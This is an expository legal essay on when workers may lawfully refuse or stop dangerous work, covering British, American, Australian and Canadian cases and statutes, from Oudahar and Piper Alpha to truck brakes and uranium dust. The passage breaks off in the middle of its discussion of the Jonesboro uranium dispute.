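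Khaled Oudahar was a chef at a London health club. In November 2008 his manager told him three times to mop the floor behind the fryers, and each time he refused. He said that maintenance work had left electric wires hanging out of the wall. The manager who handled the disciplinary case took a statement from the maintenance manager, who said that the area was safe and that Oudahar had not mentioned any danger. She believed the maintenance manager and dismissed Oudahar, partly for disobeying the instruction. The employment tribunal rejected his claim. It reasoned that because the company had looked into his explanation and genuinely disbelieved it, the company must have dismissed him for disobedience and not for protecting himself.

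The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed in *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* (2011), a judgment reproduced by Employment Cases Update. It held that the first tribunal should have decided for itself whether Oudahar reasonably believed in a serious and imminent danger and took appropriate steps. If so, the only remaining question was whether the company dismissed him for taking those steps. The company's disagreement about the danger was irrelevant. The judges pointed out that paragraphs (c), (d) and (e) all concern the employee's state of mind, not the employer's. They also thought employees would have little protection if an employer could defeat it by disagreeing. They sent the case back without deciding whether the wires were dangerous or what Oudahar had believed about them.

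When an employer and employee honestly disagree about danger, the ruling places much of the risk on the employer. An employer can investigate carefully, sincerely conclude that a task was safe, dismiss the employee for refusing it, and still lose the case. Esporta's representative objected that an employer might lose to someone who had never mentioned danger. The judges accepted that this was possible in theory, but thought it most unlikely if the employer made reasonable enquiries before the dismissal. An employer's view of the danger can still affect the result if the employee learns of it before refusing. A gas reading or an inspection report he has seen by then may make his fear unreasonable, but one obtained three weeks later cannot.

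Employers can also win by proving a different reason for the dismissal. Francesco Accattatis worked for a distributor of protective equipment and had a long record of complaints about his hours, pay and chair. In April 2020 he asked to work from home or join the government scheme that paid most of the wages of staff who had no work. The company dismissed him shortly before he reached two years' service. The employment tribunal found that staying at home was an appropriate step but that demanding to be paid while he did so was not. It also found that the company had dismissed him because it considered him difficult and his emails impertinent.

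In *Francesco Accattatis v Fortuna Group (London) Limited* (2024), Judge Auerbach, sitting in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, sent two points back to be reconsidered. The first tribunal had not considered what Accattatis knew at the time, including that a tax office helpline had told him the scheme was open to people in isolation. It had also listed several "principal reasons" for the dismissal, when the Act allows only one. If an employer dislikes both an employee's refusal and his general conduct, the tribunal has to decide which was the main reason for dismissing him.

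### Offshore work since Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards Piper Alpha's pipeline after the fire began. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. His 106 recommendations included legal protection for offshore safety representatives against victimisation.

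The representatives were already in place by then. Cecil Parkinson, the Energy Secretary, had laid *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* before Parliament in June 1989 (Hansard, 1989), and they took effect that September. Workers on a platform could then elect representatives by secret ballot, each for a group of three to forty people. A representative could investigate hazards and complaints, inspect equipment and take concerns to the installation manager, who is in charge of the platform.

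The regulations contained a special procedure for urgent danger. If at least two representatives "consider there is an imminent risk of serious personal injury" from an activity, they must raise it with the manager, who must then send a written report to a government inspector as soon as reasonably practicable. A representative may also write to the inspector directly by the fastest practicable means. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, set out the same procedure in a leaflet for offshore workers. The representatives' belief need not be reasonable for the procedure to start, presumably because it only produces a report. The procedure does not give them the power to stop the activity while they wait for an answer.

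Parliament acted on Cullen's point about victimisation in March 1992 with the *Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act 1992*. The Act let safety representatives and members of safety committees complain to an industrial tribunal, as the employment minister Michael Forsyth told the Commons (Hansard, 1992). It did not protect an ordinary driller who refused a dangerous job. Parliament repealed the Act in August 1993, after passing a general law that gave all employees the right to leave or take appropriate steps when facing serious and imminent danger. *Victimisation on health and safety grounds*, from Brightmine, a publisher for personnel managers, describes that law. The law's provisions are now in sections 44 and 100, and government orders extend British employment rights to installations on the UK continental shelf.

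Under present law, an offshore worker who reasonably believes there is a serious and imminent danger may withdraw from it or take appropriate steps against it, but has no statutory authority over anyone else's work. The installation manager, as the person in charge, can halt an operation. Regulations of 1995, on which HSE has published a guide, cover the manager's powers and permits to work. An HSE inspector can also stop an activity by serving a prohibition notice under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The inspector need only be of the opinion that the activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. OSHA's inspectors have no equivalent power and must go through a court.

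Paragraph (e) comes close to letting an ordinary worker stop a job, because a step to protect "other persons" may stop it. In *Accattatis*, Auerbach thought that the typical case under (e) was an employee who stays and immediately tackles the source of the danger. An employer may not punish a worker for pressing an emergency stop if stopping the machine was appropriate and he reasonably believed that it was about to hurt someone, but he has no right to tell colleagues to leave it off.

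An invented case, loosely modelled on the events at Piper Alpha, shows how the test would work on a platform today. A supervisor tells a technician on the night shift to restart a pump. The technician finds a permit showing that the day shift removed the pump's safety valve, but nobody has signed to confirm that it was put back. He tells the supervisor, who replies that the day shift must have finished the job by now. The technician refuses to start the pump, leaves the pump area and offers to do other work. The company flies him ashore and dismisses him. It then emerges that the valve was already back in place when he refused, and that somebody had forgotten to sign the permit.

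The technician believed there was a danger, since he named it before he refused. His belief was reasonable because one shift learns from the permit what another has left undone, and a pump without its safety valve could release gas within seconds of starting. He could not leave the platform, but paragraph (d) also covers leaving a dangerous part of the workplace. He left because of the valve, and the company dismissed him for leaving. Under *Oudahar*, the supervisor's sincere belief that the job was finished does not matter.

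The third question is the hardest for him. If he could have safely checked the valve in two minutes, the company would argue that he could reasonably have averted the danger by doing so. He would do better to offer to check it, or to ask the supervisor to send someone who could. His claim under (e) does not have that condition, but a tribunal might still ask whether a flat refusal was appropriate when a quick check would have settled the matter. If the supervisor had shown him a signed permit before he refused, his belief would probably have been unreasonable and both claims would fail.

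Suppose the supervisor then asks a second technician to start the pump, and she agrees. The first technician cannot forbid her. He can warn her, tell the installation manager, and ask two safety representatives to start the reporting procedure, but the pump may be running long before an inspector reads their report.

### Construction sites

Several sets of regulations cover danger on a building site, and an employer's duty under them is easily mistaken for a worker's right. Regulation 8 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 comes closest in British safety law to an instruction to stop. It requires every employer to have procedures for serious and imminent danger. These must enable people who face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger "to stop work and immediately proceed to a place of safety", if necessary without waiting for orders. The procedures must also keep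 people from resuming work while the danger lasts, except in special cases that the employer has set out in advance.

Regulation 8 places a duty on the employer. If a contractor lacks the procedure it requires, HSE can serve a notice or prosecute. But a bricklayer who loses his job for stopping work must still claim under section 44 or section 100 and meet its tests. The contractor's breach may help him show that his fear was reasonable, since he had no procedure to rely on.

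Workers also have duties to report danger. Under regulation 14 of the 1999 regulations, employees must tell their employer about any work situation that someone with their training would reasonably consider a serious and immediate danger. The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (the CDM Regulations) set a broader duty for building projects. Under regulation 8(5), anyone working on a project under another person's control must report to that person anything they know of that is likely to endanger themselves or others. The danger need not be immediate, and the duty applies to the self-employed as well as to employees. A scaffolder who notices a loose tie and goes to work elsewhere without reporting it may therefore break the law, even if he was entitled to leave.

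The CDM Regulations do stop some work outright. Under regulation 22, a competent person must inspect a supported excavation at the start of each shift before anyone works in it. If that person is not satisfied that the work can be done safely and reports the problem, work in the excavation must not continue until it is fixed. A supervisor cannot overrule the inspection by calling that person's concern unreasonable. Only the person carrying out the inspection has this power, though a labourer in the trench has the right to leave.

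In *Balfour Kilpatrick Ltd v Acheson* (2003), which the judges discussed in *Oudahar*, a group of employees took industrial action and refused to return to work because they believed conditions were hazardous. They lost under paragraph (c) because the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that industrial action was not a "reasonable means" of raising a safety concern. The ruling should not prevent a whole crew from leaving a trench that each member reasonably believes is about to collapse, but each would have to show his own belief.

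The refusal in *Akintola v Capita Symonds Ltd* (2010) concerned survey work in a tunnel, the kind of task that often comes before construction. In January 2008 the company sent Akintola, a senior structural engineer, to advise colleagues near Marble Arch station in London. He found he would have to climb through a manhole into a confined space. He rang his manager, who left the decision to him. The method statement, which set out how to do the job safely, required some protective equipment he did not have, so he stayed out. His colleagues went in and took photographs, and he based his advice on those.

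The company did not criticise him, but a few weeks later managers told him to write a method statement for a demolition job. He said he had no training for this and needed a risk assessment first. When they set a deadline, he resigned. He had worked there for less than six months, so he could claim unfair dismissal only by linking his resignation to the manhole under section 100(1)(d).

The employment tribunal held that there had been no serious or imminent danger in the tunnel, and the Court of Appeal thought it was entitled to reach that conclusion. A specialist team had already been inside, gas monitoring was in use, and Akintola's colleagues had tried to persuade him that it was safe. Since *Rodgers*, a tribunal should ask whether Akintola reasonably believed the tunnel was dangerous, not whether it was. That might have helped him, because an engineer who reads that he needs equipment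 he doesn't have has some reason to stay out, even if others are willing to go in. His colleagues' assurances would count against him, particularly if they told him about the gas monitoring before he refused.

He would still have lost on the fifth question. The tribunal found that he resigned because of the demand for a method statement, which had nothing to do with the manhole, and that the company was entitled to ask for it. If the company had dismissed him the day after he refused to enter the tunnel, he would have had a much better case.

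## Showing that the belief was honest and reasonable

A judge has to infer what a worker believed at the time of a refusal, using what the worker said and did. American judges have done this under several statutes besides the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and the support they require for the belief varies a good deal by statute.

### Signs of an honest belief

James Brown drove a garbage truck for City Disposal, a contractor to the city of Detroit. On Saturday, May 12, 1979, another driver's truck, number 244, nearly hit his at a landfill because its brakes had failed. The two men reported the problem to the company's mechanics, who promised to repair it. On Monday Brown's own truck broke down, and a mechanic told him the garage was too full to fix it that day. A supervisor then asked him to drive 244. Brown refused, saying that "a grease seal or something leaking" was affecting the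 brakes. A second supervisor replied that half the trucks had problems and the company could not stop for all of them. Brown asked whether he meant to "put the garbage ahead of the safety of the men", and went home. The company dismissed him the same day.

In *City Disposal Systems, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1985), the Sixth Circuit upheld a finding that Brown's fear was honest. The company had some contrary evidence. Brown thought of truck 244 as the other driver's, his own may have been more profitable to drive, and he had a conviction for passing forged documents. But what he said during the argument matched the defect that he and the other driver had reported, and he repeated the complaint in a written grievance the next day. A reason given on the spot is good evidence because the worker has not yet lost his job and has no case to prepare. The case also suggests that a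 worker can be honest about the danger even if he gains something by refusing.

A worker's conduct can support or undermine a stated fear. Darren Rodgers lost in Britain partly because he had worked all week without complaint. David Pasula, by contrast, behaved like someone who wanted the facts established. On June 1, 1978, he was operating a continuous miner, a machine that cuts coal from the face, and stopped it after about an hour and a half because the noise was hurting his ears. He asked for a noise reading, did other work while he waited, offered to take the reading himself, and asked the company to call a federal inspector. A reading or an inspection could have proved him wrong, so a worker who had invented the danger would have had good reason not to ask for either.

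Thomas Robinette was a much less sympathetic witness. His employer, United Castle Coal, had moved him from a job he liked to one tending a conveyor belt, and he had told his foreman that he usually messed up work he disliked. On June 1, 1979, by his account, a roller caught the cord of his cap lamp and cut it, leaving him in the dark. He sent for the foreman twice. While he waited, he heard coal and rock piling up and shut down the belt because he feared it would break or catch fire. He also disconnected the mine telephone and later denied this under oath. The company dismissed him and argued that he had cut the cord himself.

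In *MSHA v. United Castle Coal* (1981), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals in mine safety cases, accepted Robinette's account of the accident. A company witness had held a similar cord against a moving roller and produced only a nick, but he had done so outside the mine, with different equipment and without a miner's cap and belt pulling on the ends of the cord. The commission agreed that Robinette had lied about the telephone but did not think this proved he had lied about the lamp. Other witnesses confirmed that rock was running on the conveyor belt that day. The commission sent the case back for a narrower decision on why the company had dismissed him, since it could lawfully punish him for disconnecting the telephone.

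A miner who lies about a hazard or deliberately creates one does not act in good faith. But the commissioners did not require miners to disprove bad faith. A miner usually testifies to what he believed, and in practice the employer then has to show that he is lying.

A worker who honestly fears a danger can still lose his case if he doesn't tell his employer why he is refusing the work. Charles Conatser's employer told him to drive an 85-ton rock truck on snow-covered roads at a mine. He replied, "I can't drive a rock truck", and lost his job. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (1989) accepted that he reasonably and honestly feared the roads, but ruled against him because he had not told the company so. He had driven rock trucks before, which made his answer even harder to interpret. So under mine law, telling the employer the reason for a refusal is a separate requirement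 as well as evidence of honesty.

The worker must also be willing to resume once the employer has dealt with the danger. Michael Damron refused to operate a mill, although his supervisor had let him run it from a safer place while the company installed permanent protection. A judge at the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (1990) concluded that his refusal was not in good faith. That may have been the wrong label, because a man can remain sincerely afraid after his employer has given him good reason not to be. The D.C. Circuit put the point better in *Gilbert v. Federal Mine Safety & Health Review Commission* (1989), asking whether management had responded in such a way that the miner's fears "reasonably should have been quelled", a passage the Commission quoted when the case returned to it. An employer who ignores the complaint, or answers it as Brown's supervisor did, has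 done nothing to quell the worker's fears.

### How much support each law demands

The easiest test to meet comes from Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. On January 5, 1959, the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit, and the furnace that heated the Washington Aluminum company's machine shop had broken down overnight. The foreman remarked that if the men "had any guts at all, they would go home". Seven of the eight machinists on the shift went home, and the company dismissed them for leaving without permission.

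The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the seven men in *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). The company argued that it was already repairing the furnace. The Court said this might make the walkout unnecessary or unwise, but the reasonableness of workers' decisions to act together has no bearing on whether a labour dispute exists. The men also did not have to make a specific demand. However, the Court considered leaving a natural and reasonable response to such cold, so the case is not an example of workers winning after a foolish walkout.

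Judges can ask so little because section 7 exists to equalise bargaining power. One machinist testified that by going home "maybe we could get some heat brought into the plant". Employees may pressure an employer over a cold room just as they may over low wages, and a court does not decide whether their grievance is a good one. Section 7 does not protect action that is violent, unlawful, disloyal in ways the Court has called indefensible, or in breach of contract. The exception for breach of contract excludes many union members, whose contracts often forbid strikes.

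Brown had refused alone. His union saw no merit in his grievance and declined to pursue it, and he complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act. In 1984, in *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that one man's refusal could count as acting together. Brown's union contract said that the company could not require employees to take out unsafe vehicles, and employees had won that promise by acting together. A driver who invokes the promise continues their joint action, even if he does not mention the contract. But he must honestly and reasonably believe that the contract excuses him from the task. The Court compared such a refusal to filing a grievance, which the Act protects even if the grievance fails.

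Reasonableness therefore matters for Brown although it did not for the machinists, presumably because the contract was his only link to his colleagues. If any baseless claim about a contract were enough, section 7 would protect many purely personal complaints. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought the majority had already gone too far, since Congress had left the enforcement of contracts to the courts, not the Board. A lone worker without a contract has less protection, because the Board decided in another case that year that a non-union employee who asserts a right alone does not act in concert merely because other employees would presumably care about it.

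The Supreme Court sent Brown's case back to the Sixth Circuit, which found his belief reasonable. He knew that truck 244 had no brakes less than 48 hours earlier and that the garage could not keep up with its repairs, and neither supervisor had told him the truck was fixed. The contract also helped him because it allowed drivers to refuse unsafe equipment "unless such refusal is unjustified", which the judges read as placing the burden on the company. A contract that excused drivers only from trucks that were in fact unsafe might not have protected him.

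Miners have a right to refuse dangerous work even without a contract clause. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 does not mention refusals, but senators said during the debate that it would protect miners who refused work they believed in good faith to be dangerous. The review commission recognised the right in Pasula's case in 1980, and in Robinette's it settled on requiring a good-faith, reasonable belief in a hazard. It declined United Castle's request to adopt OSHA's five conditions instead, because OSHA's rule has to fit every kind of workplace and mining is one of the most dangerous.

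They also declined to require independent proof. Conditions in a mine can change suddenly, and a change in a remote section may have only one witness and leave little physical evidence. A miner who had to collect evidence before refusing work might stay in danger while he did so. His own testimony can therefore be enough if it is detailed, logical and credible.

Pasula himself lost in the end. A foreman, a mechanic and the union's safety committeeman listened to his machine and judged it safe. The foreman then turned to Pasula's helper, the only other person on the crew who could run it, but Pasula slapped the machine and said "nobody's going to operate it". In *Consolidation Coal Company v. Ray Marshall* (1981), the Third Circuit found that the company had dismissed him for this and not for his own refusal, and that the Act gave him no right to stop willing colleagues. The court did not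 define the right to refuse, but it said the Act protects a miner who reasonably believes he faces a danger, even if the danger turns out to be less serious than he thought.

Robinette had also stopped a machine, and the commission had approved only months earlier. The cases are compatible because Robinette switched off a belt he was responsible for, which could have started a fire if left running in the dark, whereas Pasula's machine endangered no one while it stood idle. Under mine law, a worker may take reasonable steps to make the hazard safe, but he may not decide for his colleagues whether to work.

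Congress wrote a reasonable-person test into the laws that cover drivers and railway workers. Under the truck statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, a driver who has asked for a repair and not received it may refuse to operate the vehicle for fear of serious injury. The fear is reasonable only if a "reasonable individual" in the same circumstances would conclude that the vehicle's condition created a real danger.

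The statute's second ground protects a driver who refuses because operating the vehicle "violates" a federal safety rule. This wording does not mention belief, so the driver needs an actual violation, and a reasonable mistake about the brakes is not enough. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's guidance, *§392.3 Ill or fatigued operator* (2020), mentions only this ground, so a driver who had read nothing else might think he had to be right about the violation.

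The railway statute is stricter about refusals. According to OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, the worker must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative, and a reasonable individual would have to conclude that there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury and no time to remove it without refusing. The statute is much more lenient about reports. A CSX employee named Ziparo reported that supervisors were pressing staff to make false entries in work reports, which he said caused stress and distracted people from their duties. A trial judge dismissed his claim, finding his belief that this was hazardous unreasonable. The Second Circuit reversed in 2021, holding that a good-faith report requires only an honest belief. The Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* explains that the judges reached this conclusion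 partly because Congress had expressly required reasonableness for refusals but not for reports. The difference makes sense because a mistaken refusal may stop a train, which is more disruptive than the inquiry that follows a mistaken report.

Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act requires the strongest showing. It provides that employees who stop work "in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike, so they do not break a no-strike agreement. The leading case began on April 15, 1971, at the Gateway coal mine in Pennsylvania, where a ventilation structure collapsed and the airflow in one section fell from 28,000 to 11,000 cubic feet per minute. Three foremen had nevertheless recorded normal readings that morning. The state prosecuted them for falsifying the records, and the company suspended them but later brought two back. Miners on all three shifts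 then stopped work, saying that the two men made the mine unsafe. The company offered to arbitrate, but the union refused.

An appeals court sided with the striking miners, reasoning that an arbitrator "is not staking his life" on the decision. Eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974). The union had agreed to arbitrate its disputes, which implied a promise not to strike over them. An honest belief that the work was dangerous could not alone release the union from that promise, because any employee who distrusted a colleague could then walk out and demand the colleague's dismissal. The union had to produce "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormally dangerous condition.

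Justice Douglas, the lone dissenter, objected that the majority had treated the miners' concern as a vague doubt about competence, even though the foremen had falsified safety records in a mine that the federal government classed as especially hazardous and had not contested the charges. His objection has some force, since anyone can check false entries in a logbook. But proof of what the foremen had done in April was weak evidence about the air in June. The majority doubted that the entries were enough but did not have to decide, because the trial court had ordered the two foremen suspended until an arbitrator ruled.

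The union at Gateway had to meet a higher standard because it wanted to strike after agreeing to arbitrate instead. The machinists in Baltimore had made no such agreement. If the court had accepted a sincere belief alone, it would in effect have let the union cancel the agreement whenever it sincerely thought the work was dangerous. The review commission later said that section 502 cases usually require physical evidence, a disinterested witness or an expert, and gave this as a reason not to apply the same test to a single miner.

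### Who the reasonable person is

The truck and railway statutes describe the reasonable person as someone "in the circumstances then confronting the employee", and neither mentions training. In practice judges have started from what the worker knew, so the reasonable person knows more than a passer-by but less than an expert who has inspected the equipment. In Brown's case the Sixth Circuit looked at "the objective evidence known to Brown". Brown was not a mechanic, as his remark about "a grease seal or something" shows, and he had not tried the truck before refusing it. The judges did not expect him to diagnose the fault.

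A worker's own knowledge can also make his belief unreasonable. Donald Denu refused work because he feared that a cable at a substation was still live. In *Donald Denu v. Amax Coal* (1990), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission found his belief unreasonable because he knew that someone had unplugged the only cable there and that qualified electricians were monitoring it. A worker who had just arrived and knew neither fact might have won.

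A worker's expertise can strengthen or weaken the case that a refusal was reasonable. A brake mechanic who hears air escaping may recognise a serious leak that a new driver would miss, so the mechanic can reasonably refuse on less evidence. But a mechanic who knows that a certain noise is harmless cannot use it to justify refusing, even though a beginner might.

A reasonable person also does not always defer to people with better qualifications. The three people who judged Pasula's machine safe had listened to it for three to five minutes while one of its four motors idled. Pasula had worked beside it for an hour and a half while it cut coal. A reasonable operator could have thought their visit was weak evidence that the machine was safe and kept asking for a measurement. The commissioners in Robinette's case similarly said that a miner need not obey a foreman who has not seen the conditions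 the miner faces.

They also worried that the phrase "reasonable person" could mislead judges into thinking that there is only one correct way to assess each hazard. "But the reasonable person is never there", they wrote, and reasonable people can disagree. The truck and railway statutes make this mistake more likely because their test is what a reasonable individual *would* conclude. Judges will protect more refusals if they ask instead whether a reasonable person *could* have reached the worker's conclusion. The British tribunal took this approach when it protected Marie-Pierre Herve's refusal while accepting that others would not have shared her fear.

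Facts that emerge after the refusal should normally make no difference. After Brown refused to drive truck 244, another driver used it for the rest of the day without incident. The Sixth Circuit acknowledged this but said that Brown's belief had to be "reasonable, not correct". By the same logic, if a worker refuses for no good reason, a defect found the next morning does not make his belief reasonable. The exception is a refusal based on an actual violation under the truck statute, where a later inspection may decide the case. Section 502 is less clear because the Supreme Court did not say whether the union must already have its evidence when the work stops.

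### A driver who suspects the brakes

Suppose a colleague tells a driver on Friday that a truck took twice its usual distance to stop. On Monday the dispatcher assigns the driver that truck. The driver repeats what the colleague said and asks whether anyone has checked the brakes. The dispatcher says there is no time to check, so the driver refuses and offers to take another truck. The company dismisses him, and a mechanic then finds that the brakes are sound.

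In a second version, nobody has warned the driver, and the truck shows no sign of a fault. He feels uneasy about the brakes, says so, asks for a check, and refuses to drive when he does not get one. This time the mechanic finds the brakes badly worn. The table shows the likely result of each version under each rule, with the setting adjusted where the rule requires it.

| Rule and setting | Colleague's warning, sound brakes | Uneasy feeling, worn brakes |
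|---|---|---|
| Section 7: two or more drivers with no union contract refuse together | Protected | Protected |
| Section 7: one driver invokes a contract clause on unsafe trucks | Protected, unless the contract requires an actual defect | Not protected, though he may win a grievance under the contract |
| Mine Act: the truck is at a mine | Protected | Not protected |
| Truck statute, reasonable fear | Protected | Not protected |
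| Truck statute, actual violation | Not protected | Protected if driving the truck would have broken a federal safety rule |
| Railway statute: the vehicle is a locomotive | Protected if the danger was imminent and he had no alternative | Not protected |
| Section 502: a crew stops work despite a promise not to strike | Doubtful on one colleague's word; stronger with a written defect report | Doubtful, because the crew had no evidence when it stopped |

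A commercial driver should rely on both grounds in the truck statute because they cover opposite mistakes, and he cannot know on Monday morning what the mechanic will find. He can also ask the colleague to put Friday's near miss in writing, which would help him under nearly every rule. If he has no union contract, he can ask the colleague to refuse with him. Section 7 would then protect them both even if a judge thought their fear of the brakes was foolish.

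## Judging imminence when harm is slow or uncertain

A truck with bad brakes may crash within the hour, but dust, fumes and radiation often do their worst damage years after exposure. A worker who refuses work because of such a hazard can therefore have an honest, reasonable and well-documented belief in the danger and still lose a legal case over the refusal because the danger was not imminent enough.

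### What has to be close

A worker who refuses dangerous work acts on his own judgement before anyone with authority has ruled on the danger. The imminence requirement limits this kind of self-help, which legislators accept mainly where a manager or an inspector cannot act first. Imminence therefore depends partly on how quickly other people can respond. If gas in a tank will reach a dangerous level on Thursday, workers who can get an inspector there on Wednesday should wait for the inspection, but workers whose inspector needs a week cannot wait that long.

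This purpose does not settle whether the harm, the exposure, or the last chance to prevent the harm must be close in time. All three come within seconds of each other for a roofer at an unguarded edge. But a man whose supervisor tells him to saw asbestos board would inhale the fibres today and might fall ill decades later. Nobody can take the fibres out of his lungs, so his last chance to prevent the harm is also today.

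The last chance to prevent harm can even come before anyone is exposed to the danger. Suppose a welder has to seal a pressure vessel that has a flaw inside. Nobody will be exposed until the vessel goes into service in six months, and it may hold for years after that, but nobody can reach the flaw once he has sealed it.

Given the purpose of the imminence requirement, the worker's last chance to avoid harm ought to matter most. A rule that required the harm itself to be close would make a worker exposed to asbestos stay until leaving could no longer help him. But the last chance is often hard to identify, as when exposure builds up over years and each day adds a little risk.

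### How the wordings differ

As set out in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, section 13(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers a danger that is reasonably likely to kill or badly injure someone "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" by normal enforcement. This test determines when the government may ask a federal judge for an emergency order, not when a worker may refuse work. The judge can order everyone out except the people needed to remove the danger or shut the process down safely. An order made without notice to the employer lasts at most five days. If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily fails to seek an order, an employee who may be injured as a result can sue to make the Secretary seek one.

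Read literally, section 13(a) requires the harm itself to occur before enforcement could work, which would exclude most occupational diseases. OSHA's public page *Imminent Danger* avoids this result by not requiring immediate harm from health hazards. Instead, OSHA requires a reasonable expectation that the substance is present and that exposure will shorten life or substantially reduce physical or mental efficiency. But it also requires that death or serious harm be possible "within a short time", for example before OSHA could investigate. These requirements are compatible only if the exposure, rather than the harm, must happen soon. OSHA does not state this explicitly, and its guidance on refusals is no more consistent about imminence.

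Slow exposure also makes it harder for an American worker to show that he had no time to call OSHA. Garrahan describes a pipefitter who stopped welding when the power failed and left the site in the dark, and who plainly could not have called first. Another man suffered headaches, nausea and fainting from a newly introduced chemical, and for several months refused to work with it until his employer provided ventilation and protective equipment. Garrahan thought the second man's complaint probably needed a fuller investigation than OSHA had given it, but his employer could argue that he had months to call.

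Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which most of its states and territories have adopted, avoids much of this difficulty. Under section 84, as enacted in Tasmania's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012*, a worker may refuse work if he has a reasonable concern that it would expose him to a serious risk "emanating from an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". Only the exposure has to be immediate or imminent, not the illness it may cause. NT WorkSafe's *Workers right to cease or refuse unsafe work*, guidance from the Northern Territory's regulator, lists asbestos alongside live wires and falls. Section 84 does not require the worker to show that an inspector would have come too late.

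Safe Work Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum Model WHS Act* (2022) explains that a concern may be reasonable if it is not "fanciful, illogical or irrational", and that the worker need not prove that a serious risk existed. But the memorandum also refers to "a serious and immediate or imminent risk", whereas the Act applies "imminent" to the exposure. An employer could use the memorandum's phrase to argue that a slow disease does not count. The Act's wording should prevail, and the memorandum follows it in explaining when a safety representative may direct colleagues to stop work. Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025) still contains the division on unsafe work.

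Article 13 of Convention 155, a 1981 treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), protects workers who leave a situation that they have reasonable justification to believe presents "an imminent and serious danger" to life or health. The article leaves unclear whether "danger" means the harm or the exposure. The British statute uses the same two adjectives and leaves the same question open. Mrs Justice Eady remarked in *Goldstein* that a danger such as asbestos may be imminent when the harm is not, and her remark would apply equally well to the treaty.

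### "Imminent or serious" in Canada

The Canada Labour Code covers federal workplaces and federally regulated industries, and Canada's Parliament has changed its wording on dangerous work several times. In 1978 Parliament allowed refusals over "imminent danger". It dropped the word "imminent" in 1985, but the labour board still required much the same thing. In 2000 it added potential hazards and made clear that the resulting illness could appear long after exposure. Since October 2014 the Code has defined a danger as something that could reasonably be expected to pose "an imminent or serious threat" to an exposed person's life or health before anyone can correct the hazard or alter the activity.

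The difference between "or" and the ILO's "and" was central to *Correctional Service of Canada v. Ketcheson* (2016), a decision of the Occupational Health and Safety Tribunal Canada. Pat Ketcheson was a manager at Millhaven, a maximum-security prison in Ontario. On May 7, 2015, he asked the warden to issue managers the handcuffs and pepper spray that ordinary officers already carried, and to reply by May 31. He got no reply and refused to work on June 1. A government official found that he was in danger and directed the prison service to protect its managers. The prison service appealed, arguing that Parliament had returned to the old standard of imminent danger when it removed the words "potential" and "future" in 2014.

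Peter Strahlendorf, the appeals officer, rejected that argument. He held that an imminent threat is one likely to cause harm within minutes or hours, even if the harm is as small as a cut finger. A serious threat must involve severe harm, but the harm may be days, months or sometimes years away. He gave the example of a "chemical X" that will not kill an employee today but could reasonably be expected to do so in a few years. If slow harm did not count, the employee could not refuse to handle the chemical. A government witness had given a parliamentary committee a similar account of the definition, in evidence available on openparliament.ca.

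Even a serious threat is not a danger if someone can correct the hazard before the threat begins. If the employer can install adequate ventilation before a hazardous chemical arrives, for example, the employee has no grounds to refuse. The risk must arise before the hazard can be corrected, but the illness can develop later. An employee who does face a danger need not try any other procedure before refusing, although Strahlendorf called the right to refuse an emergency back-up.

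Ketcheson lost on both counts. Nothing suggested that an inmate would attack him on June 1, a date he had chosen in advance to force a decision. As for a serious threat, Strahlendorf accepted that assaults on staff were always possible, but saw no evidence that handcuffs and spray would prevent them, particularly when officers nearby had both. This reasoning is less convincing, because equipment that cannot prevent an attack may still shorten one, and the officers' union had argued that help might take 20 to 30 seconds to arrive. The stronger point against Ketcheson is that he had described a general problem with prison policy rather than a meeting or task at which he expected trouble. Strahlendorf thought that policies, budgets and staffing levels usually belong with a safety committee, unless they make a particular task dangerous.

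### Uranium dust at Jonesboro

The longest US dispute over slow exposure concerned a munitions plant in Jonesboro, Tennessee. TNS made armour-piercing projectiles there from depleted uranium, a mildly radioactive metal whose dust can cause cancer and damage the kidneys. In *TNS, Inc. and Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, AFL–CIO* (1999), the National Labor Relations Board described how powder spilled on workers as they moved it and how people then tracked it into the locker room. A former employee told the Hiroshima Peace Media Center that at his 1979 job interview the company had compared the danger to standing next to a microwave oven.

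The state radiation agency inspected TNS's plant eight times between September 1979 and May 1981 and found shortcomings every time, but never closed it. In January 1981 TNS made some staff wear respirators full-time because there was too much uranium in the air, and planned to continue until new filtering equipment arrived in August. As the Sixth Circuit recounted in *TNS, Inc. v. N.L.R.B.* (2002), the union warned on March 10 that its members would not work after April 30, when their contract expired, unless the company corrected the safety problems. State inspectors visited that week and saw many areas that needed improvement but no crisis. The employees stopped work on May 1. TNS told them in July that it would hire permanent replacements, and when the union offered in February 1982 to return without conditions, the company refused to take them back.

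An American employer may permanently replace employees who strike for better pay. But a stoppage over abnormally dangerous conditions is not a strike under section 502, the provision at issue in *Gateway Coal*. The employees' jobs therefore depended on whether section 502 applied to a danger that builds up over years.

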